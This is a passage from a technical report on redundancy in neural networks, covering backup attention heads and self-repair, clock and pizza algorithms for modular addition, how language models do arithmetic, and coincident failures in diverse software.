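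Rushing and Nanda traced some of this suppression to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. The most helpful neuron usually differed from text to text. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled out.

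Attention heads can also suppress answers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). This head lowers the score of a token if earlier parts of the model already predict it and it appears earlier in the text, which makes the head one of the negative name movers in the name task. Head 11.10 follows the same rule one layer later. It normally suppresses the token less because 10.7 has already lowered the token's score, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the token more. The two heads apply the same rule at different points in the same stream, each acting on what remains after the parts before it. This is real backup behaviour, but it backs up the suppression of an answer. When the name movers are removed, the same rule makes both heads suppress less, which looks like a repair of name moving.

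Some heads, called counterweights, oppose the signal even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken this opposition for repair because they looked for it only after an ablation. In the name task, all seven heads that fitted the group's law relating ablation size to response were counterweights.

But counterweights can't explain all the recovery in the name task. A counterweight can stop subtracting from the margin, but the eight backups were already adding to it, and their contribution tripled. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both processes in one Pythia model with 410 million weights. As ten retrieval heads, which supply the answer there, were removed one at a time, the backups' net contribution rose and copy suppression weakened. By the tenth head, hardly any suppression was left to release. Releasing suppression can therefore make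 up for lost heads only until none is left, and further losses have to be made up in some other way.

### Looking for heads that become important

An ordinary ablation misses a backup because removing it does little harm while the main head is working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore ablates every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already gone, and gives it the score

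growth = damage without the name movers − damage with them

Damage here means how much ablating the candidate changes the model's output scores over the whole vocabulary, with likely tokens counting for more. Ablating a backup does little damage in the intact model and more damage later. Ablating a head that always matters does a lot of damage both times, and that head gets a low score.

The study then ranked the 141 remaining heads and checked where the eight known backups fell. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. Ranking the heads by ordinary ablation in the intact model gave 60 per cent, only a little better than the 50 per cent expected from a random order.

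The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any similar damage. The study searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and how far they shifted the output. Removing these instead gave an average of only 40 per cent. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either. With the scaling factors fixed at their original values, the backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth and the ranking improved.

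The study also held the backups' outputs at their original values after removing the name movers, so that the backups couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads that the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, although only four of them were on the original list. Heads beyond the known eight seem to take part in the recovery.

The evidence outside this task is weaker. Only GPT-2 small has a documented list of backups, so elsewhere the study compared its scores with how much repair each head contributed, measured by preventing the head from responding. Across twelve cases in four groups, the average rank correlation was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was positive in eleven cases, but one this small leaves most of the variation unexplained.

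### Standby copy or conditional rule

Head 10.6 is one of the eight backups. In the intact model, it gives 29 per cent of its attention to the right name but adds only 0.07 to the margin. Once the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21, compared with 0.01 for a random head. As a group, the eight backups attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads do, even when the name movers are working.

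It may be better to describe head 10.6 as following a conditional rule, such as "copy the name if no earlier head has done so", than as a standby copy of a name mover. An engineered standby unit usually depends on an outside controller to put it in charge, such as the main computer on Ariane 5. A transformer has no such controller, so whatever makes 10.6 contribute more has to reach it through the residual stream or change how the rest of the network uses its output.

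Rushing and Nanda found that backup heads sometimes move names on general text even when no other head has failed. The backups also moved names in the name task when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal that a name needs copying, but the name movers come earlier and usually copy the name and cancel the signal before the backups receive it. In that case, "backup" would describe a head's later position in the network.

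This fits what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the errors remaining in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer, so later heads make up for what earlier ones have left undone. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when its own output is added to its input, which suggests that it responds to whether its work has already been done. As evidence against the hypothesis, they report that induction heads and heads that copy the previous token did not seem to be self-repaired, and that some circuits need a particular series of steps that other layers can't easily repeat.

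The backups also seem to adjust to how much output is missing rather than switch on all at once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, and the backups' output grew by about 4, 8, 11 and 15 per cent, in step with the loss. If the backups took over only after a failure, their output would have stayed flat and then jumped.

It is less clear what activates the backups. If the name movers' output suppressed them directly, hiding that output from the backups alone should make them contribute more. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* ran the equivalent test in Pythia by cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to the backups, and the backups did not contribute more. In that model, the trigger probably passes through other components first, so the backups could be following a more complicated rule than "copy unless copied".

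Whether 10.6 is a copy therefore depends on the level of description. A name mover and a backup seem to perform the same step, finding the right name and writing it into the output, but they differ in when they perform it. The step itself is more relevant to premise 2, which concerns whether the network has two methods of choosing the name. Both groups appear to rely on the S-inhibition heads for that choice. An interchange intervention could check this by swapping in the S-inhibition heads' output from a prompt in which Anna is the repeated name. The test is whether the name movers switch to Tom, and whether the backups also do so when the name movers are removed. If the backups kept writing "Anna", they would be choosing names in some other way.

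A conditional rule also lets the parts divide the work, as a unified algorithm must. But the rule would have to be fairly rough, since self-repair on ordinary text varies so much and sometimes overcorrects.

### Two sources for one answer

Redundancy can also appear without any ablation. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's language model Llama-2 7B as it solved reasoning problems about invented categories. The model might have to work out whether Max is green, given that every dax is a wug, every wug is green and Max is a dax. It wrote out its reasoning before answering, a method called chain-of-thought.

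Dutta and colleagues found several parallel pathways that supplied the answer. Some took it from the question and others from the reasoning the model had already written. Heads that carry information from one category to a related one were mostly in the first half of the network, and heads that write the answer were mostly in the second half.

These pathways are better candidates for distinct procedures than the name movers and their backups, since they start from different text. A pathway that uses the written reasoning can copy a conclusion the model reached in earlier passes, while one that uses only the question has to work through the categories in a single pass or guess from something simpler, such as which property the question mentions most. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls the route that bypasses the written steps a shortcut.

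Pathways that draw on different sources, such as the question and the written reasoning, may still use the same procedure. Both may end with heads that find an answer in the text and copy it, which would make them copies of each other at that last step. They also meet in the later layers, so the model may have a consistent way of combining them. An experimenter could test this by planting a false step in the written reasoning, so that the two sources support different answers. If the model follows the written reasoning on some problems and the question on others, with no pattern that generalizes to new problems, that would suggest it has no single rule for combining them. If it weights each source by how reliable that source usually is, that would suggest one algorithm that uses both.

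### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours seem to have no backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models distinguish living agents from lifeless causes. A model should favour a person, such as a doctor, after "The victim was examined by the", and a thing, such as a flash, after "The victim was blinded by the". They tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, scoring each by comparing its average logit for several hundred nouns for people with its average for several hundred nouns for things.

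For each model, they ranked the connections by their estimated effect on this score and looked for a circuit that restored at least 85 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. The circuit contained 1.7 per cent of the connections in Qwen and 7 to 13 per cent in the other models. Disrupting the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 10 per cent of the difference in every model, while the most damaging of the other sets of 20 that they tried left 58 to 74 per cent.

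Punzo and colleagues then removed the whole circuit and searched what was left for a replacement. The best one restored less than 0.05 per cent of the difference. When they removed only the top 20 connections, the best replacement restored between 2 and 6 per cent. They conclude that the models have no strong compact backup circuit for this task. They add that their search could miss redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that shows up only with a different measure or different sentences.

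The result shows that premise 1 can fail for particular behaviours, but the method makes it less conclusive than it looks. Punzo and colleagues disrupted a connection by replacing its value with the one from the contrasting sentence, which gave later parts of the model a clear signal for the wrong answer. The backups in the name task, however, appear when the signal for the right answer is missing. A head that acts only when nothing else has supplied an answer might therefore stay inactive in the animacy test.

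The other difficulty is that the removed connections may include some that the backups rely on. Some of the highest scores went to the first layer's MLP block, especially its connection from the input, which seems to prepare information about the verb for the rest of the network. Removing that connection would probably deprive any later backup of information it needs. A search of this kind might also miss the backups in the name task if it removed the S-inhibition heads along with the name movers.

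## Networks that add numbers: one algorithm repeated, or many rules

Arithmetic is a good test case for the argument from redundancy because researchers understand how networks add more precisely than almost anything else networks do. Small networks trained only to add contain several pathways that run the same procedure with different settings. Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. Some researchers have described how these models add as a bag of rules and others as a single geometric method, though they studied some of the same models.

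### Adding on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers, a and b, and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p, so 9 + 7 = 3 modulo 13. Clock arithmetic works the same way, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A network that learns this task receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7, and has to pick one of p answers.

The standard account of how networks do it comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The procedure they found in it has four steps:

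1. Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and give each number t the angle 2πkt/p. At frequency 1 the numbers go once round the circle in order, and at frequency 5 each number sits five places further on than the one before. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine.
2. Combine the angles of a and b into the angle of a + b, using the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its partner for the sine.
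3. For every possible answer c, take the cosine of the difference between the angle of a + b and the angle of c. It is 1 if they match and lower if they don't.
4. Do the same at a few other frequencies and add up the results.

The score of answer c is therefore

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over the chosen frequencies, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. If p is prime, any one frequency already puts the right answer first, so the other frequencies are redundant in the sense used here.

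### Thirteen numbers and two frequencies

When p = 13, the answer to 9 + 7 is 3. At frequency 1 the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers, 2 and 4, each score 0.885. The lead is only 0.115, so a small error in the network's internal values could reverse the order. If a second pathway repeats the calculation at frequency 1 and adds its result, all the scores double and the lead grows to 0.229. If the second pathway uses frequency 5 instead, the lead is 1.311.

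| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.885 | −0.749 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.568 | 0.121 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.568 | 0.689 |
| 4 | −0.355 | −0.971 | −1.326 |
| 5 | −0.749 | 0.885 | 0.137 |
| 6 | −0.971 | −0.355 | −1.326 |

Frequency 5 helps so much because it puts the numbers in a different order around the circle. The order begins 0, 8, 3, 11, 6, 1, so the neighbours of 3 are 8 and 11. Answers that nearly tie with 3 at either frequency 1 or frequency 5 do badly at the other.

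The digits of an error-correcting code, such as the Hamming code, work in the same way. With two frequencies, each number has a list of four values, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The lead of one answer over another is half the squared distance between their lists. If both frequencies are 1, the closest lists are 0.68 apart. If the frequencies are 1 and 5, the closest lists are 1.62 apart, so the network can tolerate random disturbances about 2.4 times as large while storing the same number of values.

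Ablating the frequency-5 pathway cuts the network's lead by more than 90 per cent, but the network still answers all 169 sums correctly as long as nothing else disturbs it. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the pathway does nothing.

The two pathways are copies if the description says only "turn the numbers into angles, add the angles, compare the total with each answer", but not if it includes the frequency, because they compute different angles. The frequency-5 pathway does to 9 and 7 exactly what the frequency-1 pathway would do to 6 and 9, the remainders of 5 × 9 and 5 × 7. A programmer would write one function and call it twice with a different argument. This is not a bundle of heuristics, since each call gives the right answer for every input.

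### Inside the trained network

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds numbers modulo 113 using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With one frequency, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the best-scoring wrong answer. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35.

Several measurements support the account. The weights that run from the neurons to the answers consist almost entirely of cosine and sine waves at the five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55 per cent of their size. The formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output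 was noise that slightly hurt performance. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same procedure with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies varied between networks.

This can lead training to keep redundant pathways even if no part of the network ever fails. The usual loss keeps falling after the network gets every answer right, as long as the right answer's lead over the others keeps growing. An extra frequency increases that lead on ordinary inputs, so training favors keeping its weights at every step.

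Training did remove another kind of redundancy. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training pairs. The circle procedure then grew for about 8,000 passes while the memorised answers were still there, and weight decay removed them only afterwards. Nanda and colleagues tracked this by deleting the five frequencies from the scores at each stage and checking how well the network still did on the training pairs. In the middle period it had two quite different ways to answer them, a table and an algorithm, so premise 2 was true of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports an explanation in which a memorising and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. An experimenter who tested only the training pairs during the middle period would have had trouble telling which was the network's method.

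### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure described above the "clock" and found that some networks use a different one. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59, one with standard attention and one with attention fixed so that every head weighted all positions equally.

The difference matters because the clock has to multiply a value that comes from a by a value that comes from b, as in cos x cos y. Attention can supply such a product, because it multiplies the content at one position by a weight that depends on several positions. With fixed attention the layer can only add. The network then used a procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the pizza, which needs only addition and absolute values:

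1. Place a and b on a circle, as the clock does.
2. Take the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle.
3. Work out which line through the centre that point is on, and read off the answer.

On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and their halfway points lie on the line from 2 to 8. Each sum has its own line, and these lines cut the disc into slices. A pair's halfway point can fall on either side of the centre, so the procedure needs an absolute value.

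The pizza's score at one frequency is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor measures how far the halfway point is from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. If a and b are nearly opposite each other, the halfway point is close to the centre, where all the slices are close together, so the right answer has hardly any lead over the others.

In the example modulo 13, the numbers 9 and 3 are nearly opposite at frequency 1. The first factor is 0.121, which cuts the lead from 0.115 to 0.014. At frequency 5 they are closer together and the factor is 0.568. A pizza network with both frequencies gives the right answer a lead of 0.276, about twenty times the lead at frequency 1 alone. Two copies at frequency 1 would both be weak on 9 + 3, as Ariane's two units both failed on the same input. Using different frequencies protects the network against this built-in weakness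 as well as random noise.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting all but a few circles from the networks' representations of the numbers. With one circle, the pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. The clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right. For a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75 per cent of it.

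The pizza network had three more circles that follow a different rule, which raises the score of the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite and lowers it when they are close together. On their own, these circles got 16.7 per cent of sums right, but with all six circles the network got every sum right. In this report's terms, the three circles are a heuristic that compensates for a known weakness in a general procedure. Zhong and colleagues think they mattered more early in training, before weight decay shrank them.

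They then varied how much of the attention was fixed. Networks with little freedom to vary their attention usually learned the pizza algorithm, and networks with more learned the clock algorithm. Some seemed to be in between, which could mean that some of their circles implement the clock algorithm and others the pizza algorithm. At that level of description, such a network would contain two general procedures for the same task.

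These results do not cover most of the networks in the study. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones, passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the study does not explain how those networks add.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one algorithm. They name it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows a calculation to be split into smaller ones. Because 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders on division by 7 and by 13 determine any number from 0 to 90. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number has to be 10. A computer can therefore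 add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the one number that fits both results.

A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split like this, because it has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each neuron picks out a group of numbers that are close together on the circle at its frequency, rather than numbers that share a remainder. They call this group an approximate coset, and the neuron switches on when the right answer is in it.

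For example, if the answer modulo 13 is 3, a neuron at frequency 1 might respond to the group 2, 3, 4. A neuron at frequency 5, where the neighbours of 3 are 8 and 11, might respond to 3, 8, 11. Only 3 is in both groups. Each neuron raises the scores of the numbers in its group, and the network chooses the number with the highest total score, so it doesn't compute the overlap explicitly.

They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, their formula implies that four frequencies picked at random have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead of 0.4 over every other answer. Four is roughly the number of frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their networks.

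The experiments cover MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, many training settings, and both prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically with the modulus. In the first layer of every architecture, almost every neuron's input was close to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. In the MLPs, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron in every layer with such waves without losing any accuracy. The deeper layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. With a composite modulus of 66, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact groups, but they usually learned other frequencies too, and neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike.

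The theory doesn't cover MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the numbers, which learn all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies instead of a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why adding a layer changes this. They have tested the theory only on modular addition, although they link it to other researchers' results on networks that combine permutations.

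In a second paper from largely the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked at all the neurons of one frequency together, in hundreds of trained networks and in two that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc of halfway points in both the clock network and the pizza network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

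A calculation shows how one kind of neuron could produce both patterns. Suppose a neuron adds the waves cos(2πka/p + φ) and cos(2πkb/p + ψ), passes the total on if it is positive, and adds to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ). The phases φ and ψ set where each wave starts. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the phases are random and independent, a network of such neurons gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as neurons are added, whatever non-zero frequencies they use. Averaged over independent phases, the score is 0.135 times the clock's score. If every neuron has φ = ψ, the average is 0.212 times the pizza's score, including the factor that depends on a − b. The neurons follow the same rule in both cases, and only the relation between their phases differs.

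So at the level of waves, sums and cut-offs there may be one algorithm, even though the scores follow two formulas. But the difference between the formulas still matters. Zhong and colleagues found that their clock network's scores depended much less on a − b than their pizza network's did, and predicting which sums will fail after an ablation requires that detail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities, which is compatible with the less detailed approximate theorem.

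The unifying claim has come from only one group so far, and its template is loose, requiring only waves at several frequencies whose groups overlap at the right answer. That excludes a memorised table but would admit many networks that differ in everything else. The name is also slightly misleading about redundancy. In the exact theorem each remainder gives only part of the answer, so neither 3 modulo 7 nor 10 modulo 13 is enough without the other. With a prime modulus, every frequency favours the right answer over all others, but only by a small margin, so the network can lose one frequency and still be right.

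### Rules in language models

Language models do ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap round, and they aren't trained only to add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* covers four models: Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Pythia with 6.9 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion. Its prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", cover all four basic operations and use only numbers that the model reads as one token, which for Llama 3 means numbers up to 1,000.

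The researchers first replaced components' outputs with those from another prompt. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer there. This circuit reproduced 96 per cent of the model's performance on the four operations. In those later blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

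The researchers then looked at which prompts activate each neuron. One neuron activates for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result has a certain remainder, or when a number lies in a certain range. Many such rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds a little to the score of 158. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule. It counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped with the rule's prompts by more than 60 per cent, which is a generous standard.

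Ablations support the claim that these neurons cause the answers. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applies, and by less on other prompts. The drop was not larger partly because other rules still supported the right answer. In each saved version of Pythia tested from different stages of training, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched the prompt brought accuracy close to zero. The model therefore does not seem to have used another method before it learned the rules. On sums that the model got wrong, more neurons matched on average than on sums it got right, but they gave the right answer slightly less total support.

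### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, the same Pythia model and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and its angles on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. This takes nine values, one for the line and a cosine and sine for each circle. They call this representation a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

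To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced its internal representation of that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. Substituting the model's real representation of the right number raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. The nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, the nine directions that best summarise the data by 6.13, and a polynomial of similar size by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect, so the method is unlikely to find a helix in arbitrary data.

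In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of a + b, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this to be a version of the clock algorithm. They also modelled the input to each of 4,587 important neurons, about 1 per cent of the total, as a sum of linear and periodic terms in a, b and a + b. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with the modelled ones preserved roughly 75 per cent of the performance.

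The researchers know which blocks turn two helices into one, but they admit that they could not isolate the calculation, which is the most important step. They suppose that it uses the trigonometric identities. They also say that the clock may be one method among several, since the helix of a + b matters less in Llama than in the other two models.

The circles are partly redundant. Those of period 2 and 5 together determine a sum's last digit, by the Chinese Remainder Theorem, and the circle of period 10 determines it alone. Only the circle of period 100 and the line distinguish answers that differ by 10. If the four circles count equally, the right answer scores 4, an answer wrong by 1 scores 1.12, and one wrong by 10 scores 3.81. A model built like this should therefore be wrong by exactly 10 more often than by 1. All four circles represent 50 and 150 identically, so only the line can distinguish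 them.

### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's Claude models adds numbers and found two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the last digit is 5, so if the estimate is 92, the answer is 95, the nearest number ending in 5. This method gives the exact answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

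The two parallel pathways can't replace each other, although they look redundant on a wiring diagram because they lead to the same answer. Without the last digit, the model has only an estimate of around 92. Without the estimate, the sum could be 5, 15, 25 and so on. Premise 1 is therefore false of this pair, which is more like the remainders modulo 7 and 13 than the frequencies of a small network. Each pathway alone would count as a heuristic, but together they form a procedure that adds any two numbers, provided both work correctly.

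### Do these accounts conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* treats wave-like features as one part of a more complicated mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow for other methods alongside the clock method. Both papers locate the computation in the later MLP blocks at the last position and find that a small percentage of the neurons does most of it.

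The descriptions can even match at the level of single neurons. A neuron that reads the circle of period 10 might fire when the sum's angle is less than 60 degrees from the angle for 5, which happens for sums that end in 4, 5 or 6. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* would call this a heuristic for the result's last digit, and the helix study would call it a reading from the helix. McCracken and colleagues would call the same set of sums an approximate coset. Like *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they describe neurons that respond to a group of numbers and support every answer in it, but they conclude that the network has an algorithm, while *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* concludes that it has none.

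Labelling the neurons therefore can't settle the dispute. In the small networks, one formula with two or three settings generates all the groups, and each group of answers has the same shape wherever it lies on the circle. If a similar formula generated the language models' rules, the "bag of heuristics" would be one algorithm described one rule at a time. There would be no such formula if each rule had its own irregular boundaries, learned separately.

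The evidence so far is mixed. A single formula recovers about three-quarters of the effect of GPT-J's important neurons, so they aren't a collection of unrelated rules, but the formula doesn't explain them completely. Roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation are important only for that operation. The helix did well on addition and on subtracting 23, but worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Addition and subtraction may therefore share a method that doesn't extend to the rest of arithmetic.

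A clock with noisy parts would make mistakes too, so mistakes alone don't show that a method is missing, but their pattern is more useful. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse on larger numbers. Circles alone would not explain this, because a circle represents every number with the same precision, but a line that becomes less precise for larger numbers would.

Both studies of the open models also cover only numbers that fit into one token. The column method taught in schools handles numbers of any length because it works digit by digit and carries. Neither the helix nor the bag of heuristics, as described, includes a way to carry from one token to the next, so the unified algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose works, at most, for short sums.

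## Tests on inputs and failures

A researcher can compare two pathways by switching them off, disturbing them or giving them unusual inputs, and recording which answers go wrong. These tests avoid the disputes over what neurons represent that complicate the study of arithmetic, but each can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Which inputs suffer

Suppose a network has two pathways for one task. A researcher can ablate each one separately and measure how far the correct answer's logit falls on each of several thousand inputs. If the pathways are copies, the inputs with the largest drops should be the same for both ablations, even if one copy is stronger. If they are different heuristics, each ablation should cause the largest drops on a different kind of input. The rule-like neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* fit the second description, since removing one type did the most harm to the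 sums its rule covered.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asked whether different kinds of input depend on the same connections in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The inputs were sums of two numbers, sorted into 64 kinds by how many digits each number had. For each kind, Sun ranked the model's connections, about 79,000 in all, by an estimate of how much ablating each one would hurt performance. With a rank correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for similarity, the 64 kinds fell into about five families, such as sums of equally long numbers and sums whose first number is longer. Gemma also did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 per cent.

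Sun infers that the model does not use the fact that a + b equals b + a. The gap in accuracy is good evidence for this. The families are weaker evidence, because lowering the threshold to 0.4 merges all 64 kinds into one family. A procedure that adds column by column also has to read its digits from different positions when the numbers swap lengths, so it could use different connections for the same steps. Sun accepts that different circuits can carry out one procedure, but does not count this against the method, because a network with duplicate mechanisms takes more information to describe and should generalise less well. That may be a reason to prefer networks without duplicates, but it does not help anyone detect duplicates.

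Ablating different copies can also harm different inputs. In the pizza procedure for adding on a circle, a pathway is weak when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, and its frequency determines which numbers are opposite. Modulo 13, a pathway at frequency 1 is weakest when the numbers differ by 6 or 7, and one at frequency 5 when they differ by 4 or 9. The network would therefore be most likely to go wrong on sums like 9 + 3 with frequency 5 ablated, and on sums like 9 + 5 with frequency 1 ablated. One formula produces both lists of vulnerable sums, and multiplying every input by 5 modulo 13 turns the second list into the first, but someone who saw only the lists might infer two heuristics that handle different sums.

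Measuring accuracy can also make different heuristics look like copies. Ablation causes wrong answers only on inputs where the right answer's lead was already small, so ablating almost anything produces errors on the same inputs. Measuring the logit on every input reduces this problem, although self-repair can still hide part of the damage.

Even if a network cleanly divides its inputs among different mechanisms, a single rule could still govern the division. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how language models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and the foods they love. With 20 pairs in the list, Gemma 2 2B found the answer by its position if it was near the beginning or the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour, and it relied more on two other mechanisms, one that looks up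 the word paired with the one in the question and one that follows a direct pointer to the answer. These are different procedures for different inputs, as premise 2 requires. But a single model combining all three mechanisms predicted the next-word probabilities with 95 per cent agreement, which counts against premise 3.

### Errors on the same inputs

Copies should make the same mistakes, but shared mistakes can also occur without copying. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, written by different students, failed together about ten times as often as expected by chance. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown how this can happen without any contact between the programmers.

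Their model starts with all the programs that separate programmers might write for one job. Let θ(x) be the proportion of these programs that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because the choice of one does not affect the choice of the other. Averaging over inputs gives

P(one fails) = mean of θ = p

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = p² + variance of θ

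Even with a low failure rate, the two programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 90 per cent of programs fail on each of the hardest 10 per cent of inputs, and the average failure rate over all inputs is 10 per cent. About 1.1 per cent of programs must then fail on each of the other inputs. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.011², or about 8.1 per cent.

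| Relation between the two programs | Both fail | Second fails, given that the first does |
|---|---|---|
| Failures independent | 1% | 10% |
| Written separately, some inputs hard | 8.1% | 81% |
| Exact copies | 10% | 100% |

The separately written programs look much more like copies than like independent programs. A joint failure rate slightly below 10 per cent does not rule out copies either. Two copies that share a mistake on 8 per cent of inputs, and each fail at random on about 2 per cent of the rest, would both fail on 8.0 per cent of all inputs. The joint failure rate alone is therefore a poor way to tell copies from different procedures.

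Hard inputs also limit the benefit of diversity. In this example, a majority vote of three separately written programs would fail on 9.8 per cent of inputs, compared with 10 per cent for one program and 2.8 per cent for a vote of three that failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder case in which all programs succeed on nearly 99 per cent of inputs and at most a tenth of them fail on any other input. A vote of five reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold in that case, but a calculation that assumes independence predicts a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. If more than half of the programs fail on some input, adding programs makes the vote more likely to fail on that input.

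Programs can even fail together when their internal errors are unrelated and no input is especially hard to compute. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes this effect, which he calls error masking. Suppose two programs each work out a condition and then output "yes" if that condition or any of several others holds. An error in the condition matters only when all the others are false, which happens with probability P₀. If each program gets its condition wrong with probability e, independently of the other, then each gives a wrong output with probability eP₀ and both do with probability e²P₀. Dividing by the rate that independence predicts gives

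D = e²P₀ / (eP₀)² = 1/P₀

An "or" step masks an error in one input unless the other inputs are all false. If they are all false one time in ten, the programs fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, however rare their internal errors are. The specification Knight and Leveson used contains many such steps, and Bishop reports an analysis in which masking alone could multiply coincident failures by ten or a hundred.

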